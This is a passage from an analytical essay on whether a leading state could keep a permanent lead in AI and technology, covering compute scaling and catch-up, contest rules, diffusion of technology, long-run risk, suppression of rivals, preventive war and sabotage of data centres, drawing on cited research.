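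Economists disagree about whether ideas have become harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research had risen. The relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth had stayed fairly steady, but firms were growing more slowly for a given growth in patents. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, something other than a shortage of ideas is slowing growth, and it need not affect the leader first. But the number of patents can rise without a rise in the number of ideas, and according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), critics have also attacked the alternatives to Bloom's explanation.

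### A ceiling on performance

Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so even the richest company can no longer build a noticeably better one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to explain how a ceiling on performance helps smaller developers catch up. Better chips and algorithms make a given level of performance cheaper to reach. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach new levels of performance first, so Pilz and colleagues expect them to stay ahead unless there is a ceiling.

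Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models have such a ceiling. By "meek" models they mean those that developers train or run on a small budget. A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how badly it predicts. For a model trained with C operations, they use the formula

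loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is a floor, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. The rest, or excess loss, shrinks more and more slowly as computing power grows. To halve it, a developer needs almost 90 times as much computing power.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Every year, better chips let a dollar buy 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. One developer never raises its budget, so its effective computing power grows about 3.9-fold each year. The other, the frontier developer, also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective computing power grows 14-fold.

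| Year | Frontier developer's spending advantage | Excess loss, fixed budget | Excess loss, frontier | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 52 |

The difference first grows, because the frontier developer improves faster. It then shrinks, because the frontier developer has little excess loss left to remove while the other still has plenty. The difference peaks when both losses are falling at the same speed. If F is the yearly growth factor of the frontier developer's effective computing power and M is that of the developer with the fixed budget, the peak comes after

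ln(ln F / ln M) / (α × ln(F / M)) years

where α is the exponent in the loss formula, 0.155. With F at 14.0 and M at 3.92, this is 0.658 / 0.197, or about 3.3 years.

The starting budget does not appear in the formula, but it determines the starting year, when that budget could still pay for one of the best models. For $1,000, that was 2017. The result depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the same formula gives a peak at about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten).

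The frontier developer could not realistically keep increasing its investment at this rate for 20 years, because by then a single model would cost about $110 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changes little if investment stops growing after five years, because the frontier developer has already made most of the gains available to it.

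A rival state's budget is also unlikely to stay fixed. If both states' spending grew but the rival always spent a tenth as much as the leader, its excess loss would always be about 1.43 times the leader's. The difference between their losses would then shrink from the start, without first rising to a peak.

### What a small difference in loss means

Predicting text is of little value in itself, so the result matters only if loss tracks something useful. Gundlach and colleagues compared loss with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. As loss fell, scores rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top of the scale. The gap in scores between the two developers therefore also opens and then closes. When a task requires several correct answers in a row, the frontier developer keeps its advantage for longer.

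They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to see to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The observer would need about 2.65 tokens divided by the difference in loss, which is about 13 tokens at the peak and about 220 after 20 years. Even 220 tokens is only a couple of paragraphs, and the observer would need less on specialised subjects.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens to run, the best had moved very close to the best models at any price. Gundlach and colleagues expected this, since the cost of running a model of a given quality falls at least ninefold a year. But they called the data on training inconclusive. They had to compare models by size because developers rarely reveal how much computing power they used, and by that rough measure the gap seemed to be constant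 or growing.

A growing gap would not refute them if the peak had yet to come. For models with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), their formula predicts a peak around 2027. But the largest gap they observed in test scores came in 2023 and 2024, which doesn't fit that forecast.

Gundlach and colleagues' argument also depends on all models learning from the same human writing, which contains a limited number of skills. Models can learn other skills by trial and error or from AI-generated data, and the researchers say they are uncertain what happens in that case. Leading developers now rely heavily on these methods, so the limits of human text may not be what limits their models.

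### Why the choice of measure decides the answer

In the table of losses, the two developers converge only if the lead is measured as the difference between their losses. If it is measured as the ratio, it grows from 1.2 after one year to 52 after 20. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, identifies which measures of performance let a poorer developer catch up.

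They assume that performance never gets worse with more computing power, and that both developers' computing power grows exponentially, but at different rates. On a bounded measure, one with a ceiling, the difference always shrinks to nothing. Both developers keep improving, and neither can pass the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, it shrinks to nothing only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. (This result requires the measure to grow fairly smoothly.)

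The boundary arises because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly. With Gundlach and colleagues' numbers, the logarithm of the frontier developer's computing power rises by 2.64 a year and the other developer's by 1.37. The difference between the two logarithms grows forever, but their ratio settles at 1.93. If we take logarithms again, the difference therefore settles at ln(1.93), or about 0.66.

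| How performance depends on computing power | What happens to the difference |
|---|---|
| Any score with a maximum | Shrinks to nothing |
| Square root of log log C | Shrinks to nothing |
| log log C | Settles at 0.66 |
| log C | Grows by 1.27 a year |
| C^0.1 | Grows faster and faster |

A measure that grows more slowly than log log C barely grows, since going from 10^20 operations to 10^40 raises log log C by only 0.69. Few useful measures without a ceiling are likely to rise so slowly, so in practice the question is usually whether the measure has a ceiling.

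An ability often has one measure with a ceiling and another without. In chess, the win rate cannot exceed 100%, but playing strength might increase indefinitely. Suppose the human champion has a strength of 1 and two chess programs have strengths of 100 and 1,000. Under the ratio rule with m = 1, and with no draws, the programs beat the champion in 99.0% and 99.9% of games. If both programs become ten times stronger, the difference in their win rates against the champion falls from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09. But when they play each other, the stronger program wins 91% of games both before and after. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, which is all most people want from a chess program. The phone would still lose to a much stronger program.

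Fogelson and colleagues also pair an AI system's error rate with the length of task it can complete. If a task has n independent steps and the system fails at each with probability ε, its chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n, which is one half when n is about 0.69 / ε. A system that fails at 1% of steps can complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time, and one that fails at 0.1% can complete tasks of about 690 steps half the time. If both systems then cut their error rates tenfold, the difference between their error rates shrinks tenfold, while the difference between the task lengths they can manage grows tenfold.

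To illustrate this, they used a trend from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, by how long the tasks take people. In their example, the frontier developer's task length doubles every seven months. A developer whose budget stays at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their formulas give these figures:

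| Years after March 2023 | Task length at 50% success: frontier | Task length at 50% success: fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks: frontier | Success on one-hour tasks: fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. In the tenth year, someone who only wants help with one-hour tasks would hardly notice which developer made the model, but the cheaper model would be useless to someone who wants to hand over a project lasting several years. This difference between tasks helps explain why measures of the American lead over China disagree so widely.

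For a leader worried about its security, the right measure depends on the danger. If the danger is that a rival learns to make a particular weapon, the threshold rule applies again, so skill beyond what the weapon requires adds little, and a poorer rival will eventually learn to make it too. But if the two sides' systems compete directly, the leader can keep an advantage for as long as there is room to improve. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's computing power can sustain a gap in abilities that have no ceiling, but only delays the rival in abilities that have one.

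A frontier developer may also prolong the delay by keeping some of its better algorithms secret. On a bounded measure, its rivals still catch up eventually as long as the progress they share doesn't stop altogether. Fogelson and colleagues' result doesn't establish when they will, and a leader might be able to do a great deal with its advantage before the gap closes.

### Contests that a tiny edge can decide

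Fogelson and colleagues exclude contests in which only rank counts, such as a contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. Their method describes how a developer's performance depends on its own computing power, but a developer's rank also depends on its rivals' computing power. Rank can also jump when a small improvement carries one developer past another. Fogelson and colleagues accept that a bounded measure provides little reassurance in such a contest, because even if two models are both approaching 100%, the frontier model wins the contract every time if it is always slightly closer.

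Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about trading, law and entertainment, where a slightly better model may earn much more than its nearest competitor. In a conflict, each side can also look for situations the other handles badly. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 serious flaws in their software, and each uses an AI system to find them. One system finds 99% of the flaws and the other finds 99.9%. The scores are almost equal, but the first country still has ten flaws an enemy could exploit, while the second has one.

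Most contests also involve luck, so a tiny edge helps only if it greatly raises the chance of winning. Board games provide some of the best measurements of how much an edge matters. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI players for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A player trained with twice as much computing power as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number won.

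That is the ratio rule with m at 1. The slope Jones measured corresponds to an m of about 1.25, which gives a player with twice the computing power a 70% chance of winning and one with ten times as much a 95% chance. This relationship is hard to see in Elo ratings, the usual scale for chess players, because they are logarithmic. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that when a rating rises with the logarithm of computing power, playing strength rises as a power of computing power. Similar studies of Connect Four and Pentago found the same pattern.

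In Hex, having more computing power gives no advantage once both sides play perfectly. On a nine-by-nine board, the largest that Jones studied, an AI player could learn almost perfect play in about three hours on a single graphics card. But adding one row and one column multiplied the computing power required for perfect play by seven. If that continued, a 19-by-19 board would require about 280 million times as much as a nine-by-nine board.

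So even a game with a ceiling can leave a leader ahead for a very long time. War and espionage are much larger than any board game, and the players can change the rules by inventing weapons, so it seems unlikely that anyone is close to perfect play. A ceiling might still exist in narrower contests. If both countries in the software example eventually found every flaw, neither could attack the other that way, and their equality would make both safer.

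### When technology stops improving

Technology as a whole may also have a ceiling. For instance, the laws of physics limit how much useful work a machine can get from a given amount of energy. Technological maturity is the point where a party can do nearly everything that physics allows with the resources it has.

At that point the leader can no longer stay ahead in technology by inventing more. In the diffusion model, once the leader's growth falls to zero, the lead eventually disappears, however slowly technology spreads. If diffusion closes 10% of the gap each year, a tenfold lead would shrink to 1.1 to 1 in about 32 years. At 2% a year, it would take about 160 years.

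Once every party has the best technology physically possible, their strength depends on how much matter and energy each controls. A party with 90% of the resources can produce nine times as much as everyone else combined. Its rivals cannot overtake it with a better invention, and if all the resources within reach already have owners, they cannot erode its lead by claiming new ones. Theft, conquest or a split within the leading party could still change the shares, so the leader would have to guard what it owned, but it would not have to keep holding back its rivals' technology.

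Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought applies this to space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured all of it could increase its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. Davidson expects that a country that had far outgrown the others would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up. But if it claimed the solar system's resources while it still produced 90% of the world's output, it could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources. It might then also be able to secure all the resources beyond the solar system.

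Davidson doubts whether claiming space would make a leader more dominant than it already was, but leaves the question open. A country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries realised that taking everything would let it dominate them completely. On the other hand, whoever arrives first may have a large advantage, and the leader might persuade other countries to accept its claims by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

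Whether a leader needs to hold rivals down seems to depend on its head start. Suppose countries claim resources by sending out machines that build more machines, and that everyone's machines multiply at the same rate. If the leader begins with 60 machines and the others with 40, and they all start together, the leader ends up with 60% of the resources. If the leader's machines double three times before the others start, it has 480 against 40 and ends up with 92%. After seven doublings, its share would be 99.5%. That would take a head start of seven years if the machines doubled once a year, but only seven months if they doubled once a month. A billionfold expansion takes only 30 doublings, so there might be little time to negotiate once it had begun.

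Claiming the solar system would still suppress rivals, but the leader would have to do it only once, rather than hold down their growth forever.

Even a permanent advantage in resources might not give the leader supremacy. Under the ratio rule with m = 2, a party with 90% of the resources would have about a 99% chance of defeating all the others together, compared with 69% for a party with 60%. Under the threshold rule, the outcome depends on what the others could do with the remaining 10%. In the solar system, that 10% would be about 100 million times the energy the Earth receives from the sun, which might be more than enough for a deterrent.

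## What keeping a lead for ever requires

The argument's third premise is that the lead must hold at every future time. A government that plans fifty years ahead can ignore a very small yearly risk of losing its lead. But over an unlimited future, any constant yearly risk, however small, makes it certain that the government will eventually lose its lead.

### Small risks over a very long time

Suppose a leader has a 0.1% chance each year of losing its lead, whether through a rival's invention, a hostile alliance or a civil war. Its chance of still being ahead is 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand years.

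In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) work out when a civilisation facing yearly risks of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe could survive for ever. The same mathematics applies to keeping a lead. If H is the sum of the yearly risks over the whole future, the chance of lasting for ever is e^(−H). This chance is above zero only if H is finite, which requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero fast enough.

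| How the yearly risk changes, starting at 0.1% | Chance of still leading after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Halves after 100 years, then after 200 more, then 400 more, and so on | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| Falls by 1% every year | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, the leader becomes safer each century but still loses its lead in the end.

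Freezing technology would not solve the problem. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, a world that stops advancing keeps whatever yearly risk it had when it stopped, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. They are more hopeful about a society that keeps getting richer, because it will give up more consumption for safety, and the yearly risk can then rise for a while before falling. A leader could also spend more on its security as it grew, but its rivals might be getting richer too and could spend more on bringing it down. The extinction model includes nothing like these rivals.

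Holding rivals down reduces only the risk that comes from rivals. If a tenth of the 0.1% yearly risk comes from inside the leader's own territory, a leader that suppressed every rival completely would still face a yearly risk of 0.01%, and would have a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. So a leader that wanted to keep its lead for ever would have to control its own population as well as its rivals.

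Even that would not keep a lead literally for ever. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog essay, points out that some events would destroy any agency, whatever it did. The most likely is the heat death of the universe, after which nothing could process information. The premise makes sense only if "for ever" means for as long as anyone could hold power.

### When luck affects growth

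A leader whose rival grows at the same rate keeps its relative lead for ever, but only if growth is perfectly steady. Real growth varies with wars, financial crises and lucky discoveries.

Let μ be the average yearly change in the logarithm of the lead, which is the leader's growth rate minus the rival's. Let σ be the typical size of the random variation around that average in a single year, and let x be the logarithm of the starting lead. If μ is above zero, the chance that the rival ever draws level is

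e^(−2μx/σ²)

If μ is zero or negative, the rival is certain to draw level eventually. The formula follows from a standard result about random movement with a trend, which Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, derives for any given length of time. For a tenfold lead with σ at 10%, the chances are:

| Leader's average growth advantage | Rival draws level within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
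|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 percentage points | 6% | 91% | Certain |
| None | 2% | 47% | Certain |
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.6% | 9% | 10% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |

Once luck plays a part, equal growth is therefore not enough to keep a lead for ever, though it gives the leader an even chance of staying ahead for nearly 1,200 years. The odds are worse if security requires more than parity. If the leader needs to be three times as strong as its rival, growing half a percentage point faster leaves a 30% chance that the lead will at some time fall too low, and growing a full point faster leaves a 9% chance.

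The result depends heavily on σ, and 10% is high for large economies in peacetime. If σ is 3%, an advantage of half a percentage point reduces the chance of ever losing a tenfold lead to about one in 130 billion. That figure is not credible, because the model treats every year alike and has no sudden jumps. A new weapon or a hostile alliance could change the balance more in a year than ordinary variation does in a century.

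Diffusion makes luck more dangerous because it stops the lead from growing indefinitely. In the earlier example, the leader grows at 5% a year, the rival would grow at 2% on its own, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each year, so the lead settles at 1.35 to 1. If σ is again 10%, luck moves the lead above and below that level, and the rival is ahead about 9% of the time. A higher settled lead makes reversals rarer, but a long enough run of bad luck will still eventually bring it down to parity.

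A lead could last even against rivals that grew equally fast on average, if random variation in growth faded over time. If all the variation in the rest of history added up to no more than a century's worth at today's rate, a tenfold lead would have only a 2% chance of ever disappearing. Variation might fade in this way if technology reached its physical limits and every resource had an owner, since few surprises would remain.

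### Whether the leader can simply outgrow everyone

The leader's own growth could keep it ahead as a matter of arithmetic, although the fourth premise is that it cannot. In the diffusion example, the leader could keep a 3-to-1 lead without holding its rival down if it grew at 13% a year instead of 5%.

But at 13% a year, the leader's strength would multiply by about 440,000 every century. A self-reinforcing lead might produce such growth for a time, but no physical process could sustain it for ever. The premise is therefore probably true in the very long run, at least for leads that depend on technology, though a leader that already owned most of the available resources would not need to outgrow anyone.

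### How much growth each contest rule allows

If the leader cannot stay safe by growing and decides to limit its rival instead, the limit it needs depends on the contest rule. Suppose the leader starts with a strength of 100 and grows at 2% a year, and the rival starts with 50. Under the ratio rule, the leader wants to stay twice as strong as the rival. Under the difference rule, it wants to keep a gap of 50. Under the threshold rule, it wants to keep the rival below 80, the strength at which the rival could do unacceptable harm.

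| Year | Leader's strength | Most the rival may have: ratio rule | Difference rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 50 | 272 | 136 | 222 | 80 |
| 100 | 739 | 369 | 689 | 80 |
| 200 | 5,460 | 2,730 | 5,410 | 80 |

Under the ratio rule, the rival may grow at the same percentage rate as the leader, with no limit on how strong it becomes. The difference rule allows faster growth, because the rival may add as much each year as the leader does. That means growing at 4% a year at the start, with the rate falling towards 2% as the rival gets closer to the leader's size. Under the threshold rule, a rival growing at 2% a year may continue for about 24 years, after which its dangerous capability must stop growing.

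Random variation in growth makes the first two limits stricter. Under the ratio rule, a rival that matches the leader's growth on average will eventually get too close, so the leader has to hold the rival's average rate slightly below its own. The effect is stronger under the difference rule, because yearly variation grows with the size of the two parties while the gap stays at 50. By year 100, the leader would lose the whole gap if its strength fell by 7% in a single year.

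The ratio rule's limit also stops being mild if the leader stops growing. "As fast as the leader" then means not at all.

The threshold rule in the table applies only to whatever could do unacceptable harm, so a rival without nuclear weapons can still become rich. Aschenbrenner's proposed non-proliferation regime for superintelligence is a limit of this kind, and it would work best if the dangerous technology were easy to distinguish from everything else. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this is unusually difficult with AI. Nuclear technology is specialised and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same. Checking what a state does with its AI would mean looking into its economic and military secrets. They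 propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware. If that worked, a leader could restrict military systems and leave the rest alone.

In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a rival with a well-prepared nuclear force. Its first strike would have to destroy nearly every weapon, or its defences would have to stop nearly every missile, and it could not test either beforehand under real conditions. The rival could meanwhile add decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. It may therefore already be too late to freeze such a rival's capability, because the leader would have to take away weapons the rival already has.

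In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider that more plausible. They imagine AI that could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or an anti-missile system that removed an enemy's ability to strike back. They call the result a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue others in most ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a state could achieve only subnuclear dominance, which is not enough for a singleton.

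### How much copying the leader would have to stop

The contest rules show how strong a rival may become. The diffusion model shows how much a leader would have to do to keep it there. The settled lead is e^((g − a)/δ), where g is the leader's growth rate, a is the rival's own growth and δ is the rate of diffusion. To raise the lead from 1.35 to 3 without growing faster, the leader has to reduce a, δ or both:

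| Share of diffusion the leader blocks | δ | Own growth the rival may have |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | −6.0% |
| Half | 5% | −0.5% |
| 60% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 73% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 2% | 2.8% |

If the leader does nothing about copying, it has to push the rival's own growth down to −6% a year. Without copying, the rival would then lose technology every year, which only repeated destruction could cause. Its total growth would still settle at 5% a year, because copying would add 11 percentage points. Blocking copying is far less violent, but the leader has to stop nearly three-quarters of it, whether it happens through trade, publications, spies or emigrating engineers.

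Recovering a lost lead is also slow. After the leader cuts δ to 2.7%, its lead takes about 25 years to rise from 1.35 to 2, and 54 years to reach 2.5. A leader that starts ten times as strong does better to cut δ early. With δ at 10%, its lead takes about nine years to fall to 3, and if it cuts δ within that time, the lead never falls below 3.

Milder forms of suppression can preserve a lead only while the leader is still growing. Once that growth ends, holding a lead of 3 in technology would require the rival to discover nothing and copy nothing.

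### Stepping in only when a rival gets close

A leader could leave its rivals alone most of the time and act only when one came near a set threshold, such as two-thirds of the strength it would need to do unacceptable harm. The leader could guard against bad luck in the same way, by rebuilding its lead whenever the lead fell too low.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a policy of this kind. One state can work on nuclear weapons while another watches its progress through imperfect intelligence. If they can't agree on a deal, the watching state waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Because both the programme's progress and its discovery depend partly on chance, the first state sometimes gets the weapon before the watching state notices. At other times, progress that is only suspected causes a crisis, and the watching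 state may even fight a "mistaken" war.

A leader that attacks at earlier signs of a weapons programme will catch more programmes, but it will also start more wars against states that were nowhere near a weapon. If its spies raise a false alarm in only 1% of years, it has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm per century, and it should expect many over an unlimited future.

The warning time also depends on how fast the rival grows. A rival with a strength of 50 that grows at 2% a year needs about 24 years to reach a threshold of 80. If its strength doubled every year, as it might in a fast-moving technology, it would need about eight months. A leader that had planned to wait for clear evidence might then have to act before it had any.

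Dangerous projects may also become easier to miss. If chips and algorithms improve as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a dollar buys about 3.9 times as much effective computing power each year as the year before. At that rate, an AI project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.1 million in five years. A leader that wanted to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI would have to watch more and more small projects. Its yearly risk of missing one could therefore rise, but that risk has to fall over time for the lead to last for ever.

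The leader also has to succeed almost every time it intervenes. If it has to intervene once a century and succeeds 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of still being ahead after ten thousand years. A constant 0.01% yearly risk of losing the lead gives the same chance.

### The temptation to settle it with a war

A leader might therefore prefer to act only once. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) study two states that bargain over a continuing stream of benefits while a new weapon may spread from one to the other. They find that a preventive war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. The war happens because neither state can commit not to exploit a stronger position later.

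A stripped-down version of their model shows what a long horizon does. Suppose the leader would win a war today with a chance of 0.80, but only 0.50 once its rival has the new weapon, and that in peacetime each side gets a share of the benefits equal to its chance of winning. After the rival gets the weapon, the leader loses 30% of the benefits every year. If the rival has a chance λ of getting it in any year, and the leader discounts future benefits at a rate r, then waiting costs the leader, on average,

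0.30 × λ / (λ + r)

of the benefits. The leader does better to fight now if the lasting damage from a war would cost it less than that.

If the danger is slow, with λ at 1% a year, a leader that discounts the future at 3% a year would fight only if it would lose less than 7.5% of the benefits in the war. One that discounts at 0.1%, and so cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present, would accept losing up to 27%. Under the third premise, a leader therefore has a reason to fight much more destructive wars over the same danger.

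The rival could try to keep the peace by making concessions before it gets the weapon. Bas and Coe think this fails when the weapon matters most. After each concession, the leader would still expect to lose ground once the rival got the weapon, and would demand another. The concessions needed would soon threaten the rival's existence.

Their model also assumes that whoever wins the war keeps everything from then on, which is doubtful over a thousand years. Conquered provinces can rebel, and the conqueror's generals can turn on it. Bas and Coe mention that a limited attack would probably do less damage than a full war, but that the attacker might have to repeat it.

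The same problem affects any other irreversible step, such as claiming most of the solar system's resources. Whoever takes the step still needs the ability to stop new rivals from undoing it, and Bostrom builds that ability into the definition of a singleton. Keeping a lead for ever seems to require a standing ability to stop any rival, unless something else makes rivals harmless, but it may not require holding anyone down continuously.

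A threat that the leader never carries out can still count as suppression, because a rival that gives up a weapons programme for fear of attack is weaker than it would otherwise have been. How much the rival loses depends on what the threat covers. It might lose very little from a ban on one kind of weapon, but a ban on large computers could leave it much poorer.

### When suppression costs the leader too much

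Suppression improves a lead only if it slows the rival more than it slows the leader. Under the ratio rule, these slowdowns are compared in percentage points of growth. A trade ban that takes half a point from the leader's growth and one point from the rival's therefore improves the lead, while a ban with the reverse effects worsens it.

The test is harder to pass under the difference rule, particularly for a leader with a large lead. If the leader is ten times as strong as its rival, one percentage point of growth adds as much to the leader's strength as ten points add to the rival's. A ban that slowed the leader's growth by 0.2 points would therefore have to slow the rival's by more than two points. Under the threshold rule, the leader might accept almost any loss as long as the rival stayed below the threshold and the leader could still enforce the limit.

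Blocking copying increases the settled lead only if it reduces diffusion (δ) by a larger percentage than it reduces g − a. Suppose a ban on exports and foreign researchers lowers the leader's growth from 5% to 4%, so that g − a falls by a third, from three points to two. If diffusion falls only from 10% to 8%, the settled lead drops from 1.35 to 1.28, and the leader is weaker in both absolute and relative terms. If diffusion falls to 5%, the lead rises to 1.49.

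A rival may also respond to a ban by doing more research of its own. If a ban cut diffusion to 7% but raised the rival's own growth from 2% to 3%, the settled lead would be 1.33, slightly smaller than before the ban.

Over a long period, a leader loses more from slower growth than from giving up a fixed share of its output, even if the slower growth does less harm at first. A spy service that takes a constant 5% of the leader's output leaves it 5% weaker, however long the service runs. A policy that cuts the leader's yearly growth by 0.2 percentage points does more harm than that after 26 years, and after 500 years leaves it with 37% of the strength it would have had. A leader that intends to suppress rivals for ever should therefore be most wary of methods that slow its own research.

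### What rivals do when they see it coming

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals will sabotage any state that bids for a monopoly on superintelligence, rather than wait passively for the leader to act, as they have in the discussion so far. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The rival would start by spying on the project. It might then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. A leader could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion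 dollars. The rival could also sabotage the buried data centres while they were being built.

Sabotage can undo much of the gain from suppression. Suppose the leader has cut diffusion to 2.7% and expects its lead to settle at 3. If sabotage takes one percentage point from the leader's growth, the lead settles at about 2.1 instead.

But sabotage has limits, whichever side carries it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI also advances through better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on any particular data centre, so attacks on data centres would probably slow progress without stopping it for good. Better security could also make hacking and covert sabotage fail, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. If states hid their projects, one of them might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there. Hendrycks and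 colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for inspections and other agreements, and do not want it to last indefinitely.

It is also uncertain whether states would go as far as war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but doubts that they would do so over AI, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and an attacker might be unable to eliminate the rival's programme. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also think war is unlikely. They think an attack is relatively more likely from a leader trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from a state trying to prevent a monopoly.

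Governments' beliefs may matter more than what is technically possible. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were unrealistic. The threatened party can hide and harden its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or try to reassure the other side. The threat of retaliation does little to deter covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

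Being good at limited attacks can make matters worse for the attacker. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) models a rising state whose opponent can accept its rise, go to war, or "hassle" it by using limited force to slow it down. Hassling can be a less damaging substitute for war. But the rising state doesn't know exactly how far it can go before its opponent responds. If the opponent is bad at hassling, any extra investment in weapons carries a serious risk of war, so the rising state holds back. If the opponent is good at hassling, the rising state can expect air strikes or cyberattacks instead, so it may invest more. In Schram's illustration, it might refuse to invest 10% more if that made war 10% more likely, but accept the same increase in risk in return for 90% more investment. The result can be more hassling, more war and a stronger rival. A leader that is good at sabotage could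 therefore end up having to use it constantly.

The leader could try to reassure its rivals by promising never to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable if it alone had very powerful AI. The paper finds this difficult when rivals are sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power, which is the hardest case. A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it outweighs what an aggressive government could gain by conquest, and that gain might be enormous. Governments also change, and a later one might not want to keep the promise. If a dozen governments held office each century, and each had a 2% chance of wanting to dominate its rivals, the chance that at least one would want to do so would be 22% over a century and 91% over a thousand years.

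Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", irreversible steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the leader to threaten its rivals' survival. Such a guarantee might bind later governments too. But a leader that wants to keep its lead for ever must also be able to stop any rival, and few ways of stopping a determined rival would leave that rival confident of its survival.

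A leader can reassure rivals more easily when they are unsure that it will gain such power, or expect its advantage to be temporary. Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up needs to trust the leader's promises only until then. A leader that openly seeks a permanent lead will find it much harder to reassure its rivals, because they have less reason to wait.

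## What attempts to hold back rivals have achieved

Suppression may slow a rival's growth permanently, or it may only delay the rival. In the opening example, the leader's tenfold lead lasts 115 years. If the leader stopped the rival's growth completely for five years and then gave up, the lead would last 125 years. If it permanently took one percentage point off the rival's growth rate, the lead would last 230 years.

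In the best-known attempts, leading countries mainly tried to stop their technology from spreading. Britain restricted the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

### Britain's machines and workers

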